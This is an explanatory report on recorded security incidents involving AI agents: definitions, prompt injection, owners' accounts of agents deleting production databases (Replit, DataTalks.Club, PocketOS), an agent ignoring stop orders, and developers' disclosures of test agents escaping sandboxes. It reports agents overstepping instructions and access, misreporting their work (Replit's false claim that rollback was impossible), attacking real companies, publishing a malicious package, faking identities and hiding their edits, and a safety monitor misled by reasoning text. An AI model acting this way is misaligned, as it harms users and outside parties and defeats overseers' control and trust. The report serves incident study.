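# Recorded security incidents involving semi-autonomous AI systems: unintended behaviour and malicious use

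## What counts as an incident and how the cases are sorted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. An agent can delete files, send mail or move money for its user, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Since 2025, victims, AI companies, researchers and governments have reported cases in which agents caused damage. Some agents wiped their owners' data, some broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and criminals or states used others. People use "incident", "attack" and "autonomous" in several senses when describing these events, so the terms must be defined before the cases can be compared.

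### How an agent works and how much it does alone

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline with agents that work in a cycle. The model receives its standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools, and replies with one action. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task done. The transcript is the stored record of the messages, reasoning text and tool calls in one run. Coding agents act by typing commands to a computer, browser agents by filling in web forms, and wallet agents by transferring cryptocurrency. Many agents also load tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic in late 2024 that lets agents call tools published by other parties.

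This cycle changes what an investigator has to look at. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They observe that an incident involving an older AI system may consist of one input and one output, while one involving an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory. Harm may arise from the way the components interact, even if each performs as expected.

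A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps without approval of each one, within a task that a person has set. The term is one of four levels that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, use in their catalogue of publicly disclosed agent events. (Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare.)

| Level | What marks it | Example |
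|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The system responds within an interaction that the user started, and has no continuing task of its own | EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieved a crafted email while serving its user |
| Approval-gated copilot | A consequential action or tool connection passes an explicit confirmation step | A coding tool that waits for a person to confirm each command |
| Semi-autonomous | The agent takes several consequential steps without approval of each, inside a delegated task | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database during a coding job |
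| Fully autonomous | A continuing loop acts with no person checking at the time | The Remoteli bot, which chose and published posts from text it monitored |

Kumar and colleagues assign the level by the authority the system exercised in the event, not by what its maker advertises. This matters because the same product can operate at different levels at different times. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, unattended and with the approval prompts skipped. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the autonomy that designers intend from the autonomy in effect during an incident. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, they place the event near the low-autonomy end of the spectrum when a person approved the code before it went live, and near the high-autonomy end when the user had authorised the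 agent to act continuously.

Applying the rule requires information that public accounts seldom include. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool privileges for any of their 487 records, so the label "semi-autonomous" is usually based on what the agent did and on someone's recollection of who approved it.

### Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities and demonstrations

The most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out for the OECD: an incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

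- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition, as clarified, covers most agent cases. "Use" includes intentional misuse, so a criminal's attack with an AI system can count as an incident. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Events that arise when AI systems, including agents, interact with one another also count.

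In the same scheme, a hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this scheme with others that define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "near harm" events as incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", in which harm must have occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also mostly requires harm, but it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test meant to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

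Two accurate counts of "AI incidents" can differ widely because they define the term differently. If an agent leaves its sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it) but stops before it touches anyone's property, the event counts as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The AI Incident Database could list the same event as an incident, and the developer would not have to file a serious-incident report under the AI Act.

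A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Security researchers often give it a public number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone affected can track and repair it. In a research demonstration, somebody exploits the flaw, usually under controlled conditions, to prove that harm is possible.

Realised harm, by contrast, is a consequence that a real party suffered. Kumar and colleagues apply this definition strictly and classify a proof of concept as "demonstrated" even when the researcher ran it against a live product. They classify EchoLeak this way because no source documented harm to a customer, although the paper that describes it has "real-world" in its title. The classification does not depend on whether the attacker was a researcher or a criminal. One research demonstration in their catalogue counts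 as realised because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, and an attack by criminals can fail and harm nobody. They therefore record how an event came to light separately from what it did.

Wang and colleagues use a broader definition, counting any case in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. They include demonstrations on shipped products and companies' own tests alongside damage in the field. This suits a study of mechanisms, since a demonstration can reveal a mechanism as well as a disaster can, but it would give misleading estimates of damage.

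### Two pictures of who suffers the harm

Safety reporting and security reporting developed around different victims. Pustozerova and colleagues describe safety work as protecting people outside the AI system from dangers the system creates. Security work aims to protect the system itself from malicious outsiders who exploit its weaknesses and harm its operator. An investigator who thinks in terms of safety looks for a failure of the model and the people it hurt, while one who thinks in terms of security looks for an attacker, an entry point and something to patch.

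The AI Act requires an incident to be reported only if it leads to one of the harms the Act lists, so an attacker gaining control of an agent does not by itself trigger the duty. Security teams would want to know about the compromise even if no such harm followed.

Agents that break into outside companies fit neither category well. The company affected sees an intrusion, which security reporting is designed to cover, but the intrusion comes from the AI system's operator, who may not have intended it. Pustozerova and colleagues mention cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to external systems, and treat them as borderline for their subject. Their proposed description of an agent might fit these cases, but they designed it for agents that someone had attacked.

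### Three situations

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) sorts security incidents by whether the AI is the target, the tool of the attack, or part of the affected infrastructure. These categories work for planning responses, which is their purpose, but they work less well for questions of cause and intent. An agent that an attacker has taken over is both target and tool, and an agent that does harm unprompted has no obvious place. Sorting by the attacker's position, if there is an attacker, avoids both problems.

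Unintended behaviour is harmful action by an agent that its operator did not want and no attacker triggered. In July 2025, for example, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to change nothing. In these cases, the cause is internal to the agent or its operator's set-up, which includes the model, its instructions, its permissions and the systems it can reach. The harm can still spread to other companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Wang and colleagues, no attacker directed them, so the breach counts as unintended behaviour.

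Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to attack others. For example, a criminal gang might direct a coding agent to break into companies and steal customer records. In such cases, the agent may do exactly what its user asks. The person, gang or state body behind an attack is called the threat actor.

A hijacked agent belongs to one party while an attacker steers it against that party or others. EchoLeak shows the pattern: researchers found that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose its user's data. (By the table above Copilot acted as an assistant in that case, short of semi-autonomous, but the same kind of attack works on agents with more freedom.)

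The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Agents have to read outside material to do their work, such as emails, web pages, support tickets and documents. That material enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next action, alongside the user's request. The model may then treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction from the user, and the stranger can try to make the agent do anything it has permission to do. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that the attacker needs no direct control over the agent and no part in the model's training, because the planted text works while the agent is running.

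Wang and colleagues label the adversary in each incident as the author of content the agent read, the supplier of a component it used, a party conversing with it, its owner, or nobody. The first three labels describe hijacking through planted text, a tampered tool and persuasion, respectively. A malicious owner corresponds to misuse, and "nobody" to unintended behaviour.

These labels are fairly stable. Wang and colleagues had two language models from different companies label the incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement ranged from 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm to 0.88 on who the adversary was. This suggests that placing a case in one of the three situations is easier than judging what the AI contributed to it. Models that read the same summaries can share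 the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

### Whether the AI played a material role

The AI was incidental to an accident if the harm would have happened at the same speed and scale with an ordinary script or a person in place of the agent. This is a more demanding test than whether an agent was involved, which proves little by itself.

A dispute about outages at Amazon depends on this test. In February 2026 the Financial Times cited anonymous company sources who blamed internal use of Amazon's AI tools for at least two outages. According to TechTarget, one source said the coding agent Kiro had "determined that the best course of action" was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon acknowledged one interruption, to a tool that cloud customers use to track their costs, and called the claim of a second event affecting its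 cloud business entirely false. It blamed a misconfigured role (a faulty set of access permissions) and argued that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Amazon's reply substitutes a person for the agent, as the test requires. It shows that anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but not whether an engineer doing the same job would have chosen to.

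The parties also mean different things by "cause". A root cause is a condition without which the harm would not have occurred, so an incident can have several. If the anonymous account is right, either correct permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. Amazon names the permissions as the cause. When a report gives several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Both approaches are defensible, the first for fixing access controls and the second for studying how agents behave, but they will produce different statistics.

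Misuse cases are compared with what attackers could do with the tools and people they had before. A gang that used a model to polish a fraudulent email would probably have sent the email anyway. The AI made a difference if an agent worked through dozens of victims at once and chose each step based on what it had just found, because a fixed script cannot adapt in that way and a human team would have needed more time or more people.

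Existing records cover questions related to whether an AI agent played a material role in an incident, but not that question itself. Kumar and colleagues record whether the agent acted, whether the AI was the target, whether a person acted on its output, or whether someone merely elicited a response from it. They flag this classification as debatable for 113 of their 487 records. Even when the agent did act, a script might have done the same. Wang and colleagues use a method closer to what is needed, a matched control, which is a copy of a test that lacks only the suspected cause. However, their controls remove the hazard, while a test of material role must keep the hazard and replace the agent.

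### Four questions for every case

Any reported case raises the questions of whether the event happened, what caused it, how much of it the AI did, and what anyone intended. Evidence that answers one of these questions often leaves the others open.

Evidence that an event happened comes mostly from records: the victim's logs, a company's admission, or indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that others can use to check for the same attack). Even a well-documented loss can be attributed to the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues cite a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the deletion was due to human error.

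The cause of an incident may be a permission, an instruction, planted text or a model's choice. When there is an attacker, investigators also consider attribution, which means judging who, or which system, carried out the attack. The AI's material role is how much it did. Investigators may be certain who the attacker was without knowing how much of the work the agent did, and even a full transcript of the agent's steps may not show who started it.

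Intent is the hardest to establish. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the schemes that Sidhu and colleagues review, records intent separately from the entity that caused the harm. Investigators can judge a person's intent from what they asked for, concealed and gained. For an agent, they can compare its actions with its task and with what it had read by then. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues exclude such accounts from their evidence on causes because agents misreport what they have done, as Replit's agent did after it deleted the database.

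## Accounts from users and companies whose own agents did damage

The owner of an agent that did damage is often the first to describe it publicly. Owners know what they lost, and they usually still have the conversation in which the agent did the work. But they may want to reassure customers or blame a supplier, and the companies that make and host the agents have products to defend. An account is more credible when a second party who could check the facts confirms it, particularly if doing so embarrasses that party.

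### Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a forum for software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. Tom's Hardware reported that by the eighth day he was complaining of lies and half-truths in an apology email he had asked the agent to write, though he still liked its ideas and its prose.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is to change the software. Wang and colleagues note that he had also told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. But the agent had a task that seemed to require changing the database. It also had credentials for the production database, which the live application used, because Replit did not then automatically separate development work from live data. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted this database, which held records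 on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025), a small news blog.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The rollback worked, according to a post he wrote on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known the options. Replit's own documentation, which The Stack quotes, lists database changes among those a rollback reverses.

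Lemkin also accused the agent of lying and of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. The successful recovery proves that the agent's statement about the rollback was false, but not that it lied, which would require it to have had the right answer and withheld it. The agent's admission that it had broken the freeze is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was agreeing with a leading question. Lemkin had asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze.

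Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which he called "unacceptable", and he offered Lemkin a refund. Over that weekend Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad could check Replit's own systems and had a commercial reason to deny the deletion, so his confirmation settles that it happened. It also supports the view that one root cause was the database shared between development and production, which Wang and colleagues later tested in a laboratory rebuild. Replit did not yet claim to know the rest, and Masad promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened.

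### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers data courses, gives the fullest account of an accidental deletion. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, he describes how Claude Code removed the whole course platform on the evening of 26 February 2026, and he blames himself.

He was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, with a tool called Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description, and it keeps a "state file" that records what it has built. Grigorev had added the new site to the set-up that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then happened in four steps:

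1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again, until he noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, with its state file, to the new machine and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
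3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he did not notice. Terraform's record now described the live course platform.
4. The agent announced that it could not finish the job piece by piece and would have Terraform remove what Terraform had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table of 1,943,200 rows.

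The deletion had several root causes. A file missing from a new laptop started the sequence, but the deletion also required the shared infrastructure, the agent's swap of the state files and the owner's consent. Fortune (2026) names only the first cause, which it describes as a small set-up mistake. Grigorev concentrates on his own part, saying that he delegated commands he should have reviewed and had never fully tested his backups. He now runs every destructive command himself.

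The agent's role is hard to separate from Grigorev's. The agent chose both the state file swap and the complete removal, and Grigorev approved the removal without knowing about the swap. Terraform would have run the same command for a person, and an engineer working late might also have mixed up two state files. AWS confirmed the deletion to Grigorev in a support ticket, so the public has that confirmation only second-hand. His account is still good evidence because it includes clock times and his own mistakes, and he gains little by taking the blame.

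### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts and files. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. According to her explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the surrounding program condenses the earlier part. If the condensed version omits an instruction, the model continues without it.

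Her screenshots show four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., three of them orders to stop, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting mail, but not why it continued, because she sent the orders to stop while the deletion was under way. The screenshots are consistent with either the program not yet having passed her orders to the model or the model having received them and carried on.

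Accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports over 200 deleted emails, while NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* says the agent deleted her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails and attributes the account to Yue. All three trace back to her own posts. The database's caution suits a case with one witness, although Yue had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally.

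### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, but the volume contained live data. Crane says this took nine seconds from start to finish.

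The agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

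Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the company's system received a properly authenticated request to delete the volume and carried it out. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, gave them no such period until the company changed it that week. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Tom's Hardware read the post as a partial admission of fault.

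Railway also recovered the database. Crane was therefore right about the deletion but wrong, through no fault of his own, about how much data was permanently lost. Lemkin and Grigorev had also feared a permanent loss before their data was recovered. The actual harm to PocketOS was a chaotic weekend for its customers and a great deal of manual work, which is serious for a small business but much less than the headlines suggest. For example, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) leads with the deletion and the apology.

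The agent apologized when Crane asked why it had deleted the database. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some of the details came from the chatbot.

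The agent's list of the rules it broke is more trustworthy than its claim to have guessed. A model answers such a question by writing new text from what is in its context at that point, including its rules, the record of its commands and the user's question. It can therefore list its rules correctly, and Crane found that the list matched Cursor's published instructions and his own. The claim to have guessed is a plausible reading of the record that Crane could have reached himself, but no evidence shows that it describes the process that produced the command. The agent's reasoning text from before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post does not include it.

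### Wrong advice at Meta

The Information first reported a March 2026 incident at Meta, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it gave other staff access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta rated it SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The agent deleted nothing, and Meta disputes whether it did anything at all.

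Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports the company's defence. According to Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, the agent took no action except to answer a question, a footer marked the answer as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. Meta also argued that the employee could have checked the advice before following it, and that a human colleague could have given the same bad advice. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the internal review found additional, unspecified issues behind the breach, so the wrong answer may not have been enough to cause the breach by itself.

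The agent can be faulted because posting the answer was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. If the answer had gone only to the engineer who requested it, as intended, that engineer could have read it first and might have caught the mistake. The Verge adds that a person might have tested the advice or thought harder before sharing it, but that nobody outside the company knows whether the engineer planned to post the answer anyway.

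The result of the material-role test here depends on what kind of person is imagined in the agent's place. A careless colleague who posted the same advice would have caused the same exposure, at the same speed and scale, but a careful one would not have. The wrong answer helped cause the breach, but a chatbot that couldn't take actions could have given the same answer, and an employee took the step that exposed the data. The agent's autonomy made a difference only if the engineer would have stopped the answer from being posted, and it is not known whether the engineer would have done so.

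Some retellings leave out the employee. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, goes straight from the agent's advice to the exposure. It also treats OpenClaw as Meta's own agent, although Clayton had only compared Meta's in-house tool to OpenClaw.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Employees blamed an outage at AWS on Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells, so the company had a commercial interest in how it answered them. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about the deletion, saying that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December 2025 and that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Amazon says that its cost-tracking tool failed in only one of 39 geographic regions and that no customer contacted the company about the problem. It calls the interruption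 brief but doesn't say how long it lasted.

A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people who operated them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but notes that in this case an agent made it.

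Amazon's best argument is that the right permissions would have blocked the deletion, whether a person or an AI tool attempted it. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, and the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. If true, this would be a good answer to the claim that agents are less reliable than engineers, but the newspaper's report includes no figures to support it.

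After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder argues that adding such safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the explanation of user error. This objection is weak, because peer review is as sensible a remedy for engineers' mistakes as for agents' mistakes. The change does suggest that AWS had previously relied on one person's judgment for this access.

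Whether Kiro materially contributed to the outage depends on what an engineer would have done in its place. Engineers sometimes repair a cloud environment by deleting and rebuilding it, and if that was the normal remedy here, Kiro's role was incidental. If an engineer would have made a small correction instead, the agent's choice turned a minor job into a 13-hour outage. Amazon's internal postmortem may contain the answer, but the company did not mention in its public reply what Kiro was asked to do or what it chose. The faulty permissions are well established because both sides describe them. The account of the agent's decision comes from anonymous sources, and its material role remains unproven.

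The two sides also disagreed about which part of Amazon another, earlier outage had hit. Three employees told the Financial Times that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in it. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error, then publicly denied that a second event had occurred at AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

A similar exchange followed in March, after reports that AI-written code had caused outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks both rebuttals as a company "coping". It is fair to criticise their defensive tone, but the tone is little evidence of what caused the outages.

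### "Agent error" and "user error"

In most of these cases, both labels describe part of what happened. A person gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it badly. Choosing one label mainly assigns responsibility, and the parties chose differently. Grigorev blamed himself. Crane, who had created the token and stored it where the agent could find it, blamed Cursor and Railway. Amazon blamed its engineer's permissions, whereas Masad, who also sells a coding agent, accepted that the deletion should have been impossible.

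Third parties can present one side's account as fact. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised and the event as a malfunction, although the Financial Times' sources had said that engineers allowed the changes.

The headline that blamed agent error for the deleted Swedish television season was apparently wrong from the start. The broadcaster blamed human error, and Wang and colleagues count the case among the 2 of their 253 incident records that conflict with their sources. The broadcaster was investigating itself, and "human error" could in principle include giving an agent too much freedom, but the headline gives no reason to blame the agent instead. Records that contradict their sources this directly seem to be rare. Smaller mistakes are common, and Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the records, usually in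 a number, a date or the name of a model.

### From the loss to the cause

Owners' accounts are most reliable about what was deleted and which command deleted it. Grigorev could count the rows after the restoration, and Railway had received the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. The owner, the host and the agent's maker can each check part of this evidence, whatever they think of AI.

None of these records shows why the model made its choice. Abdelwahab writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway's evidence was the request, which looked the same as one from an ordinary script. An owner also sees only one run. The same model might have asked for permission in a second run, and another model might have deleted the data every time. To find out whether a model does this rarely or regularly, somebody has to repeat the situation and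 vary one thing at a time, which no owner can do with a live database.

Yue came closer than most to explaining what went wrong in her own case. After she posted about compaction, another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find before the incident. She wrote that she might have missed one, and that she had not yet figured that part out.

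## Developers' and test bodies' disclosures of agents that acted outside their tests

Unlike the owners of damaged databases, AI developers and test bodies keep transcripts of many thousands of runs and can restart a model from any point in a run, change one detail and see whether it acts differently. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such records to report on agents that had gone beyond the limits of their tests. Each had set up or commissioned the test it reported on, so each was also reporting on its own mistakes.

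### How a security test can reach real systems

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could carry out a cyberattack, usually with a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model receives a fictional scenario and, without being told how, has to break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag".

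Testers usually switch off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in the versions customers use, because they would learn little about a model's abilities if the filters stopped it from attacking. The safety of the test then depends heavily on the network being closed. In a closed network, every machine the agent can reach is there for the test, so the tester has little reason to list the permitted targets. If the network is connected to the internet by mistake, the same instructions can lead the agent to search other people's computers.

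This happened in exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, built for Anthropic. The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told its models they had none, although the machines were online, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

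### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. It published them on 30 July and added a fourth in a longer assessment on 9 September.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it reached | How the run ended |
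|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | A third party's machine, with credentials and one person's personal information | It used up the amount of text allowed for the run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
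| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | 15 outside systems that ran its malicious package, and one security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's internet-facing application and files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic rated the impact of the Opus 4.7 incident as the most serious of the first three. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's domain. In four runs, the model failed to find the flag on the intended target, then found the real company's website and attacked that instead.

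Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, after spending most of the session trying to get an account there. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but anyone who installed it before then would have run its code. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model had no information about this firm when it published the package.

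By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public might never have heard of these cases without the company's own search, so it matters how thorough that search was.

### A search that missed a case

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. To publish quickly, the company had an AI agent do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, before the earliest incident in the July report, from April.

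Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second search was far broader, but it still depended on a model's judgment. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor built on another Claude model, which flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's reasoning text repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The September search found this run, so it avoided that failure, but finding four known cases is weak evidence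 that it would have found every unknown one.

The six runs that Anthropic reported in July also give no useful rate of misbehaviour, because the total of 141,006 is the number of runs in which the internet may have been reachable, whether or not the model had any reason to look for it.

### AISI's 122 runs

According to the *Incident Report* published in August by AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within about an hour.

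AISI ran a security challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

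In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

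The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI reports that some actions had limited effects outside the test, but it found no resulting harm, so the case was a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Willison introduced the case by saying that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which describes the attempts more accurately than their results.

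AISI had made the task harder than it intended. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but it does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had not been clear to the institute that safety-trained models needed this instruction.

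### Reports from other developers and testers

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a milder case. The company had told an internal model to post the results of a benchmark task only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model posted them publicly on GitHub. The benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub. However, the model had to get out of its sandbox to post there, so the conflicting instructions do not fully explain what it did. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. The harm was slight. Other participants in the benchmark saw the method and used it in their own entries before OpenAI closed the post.

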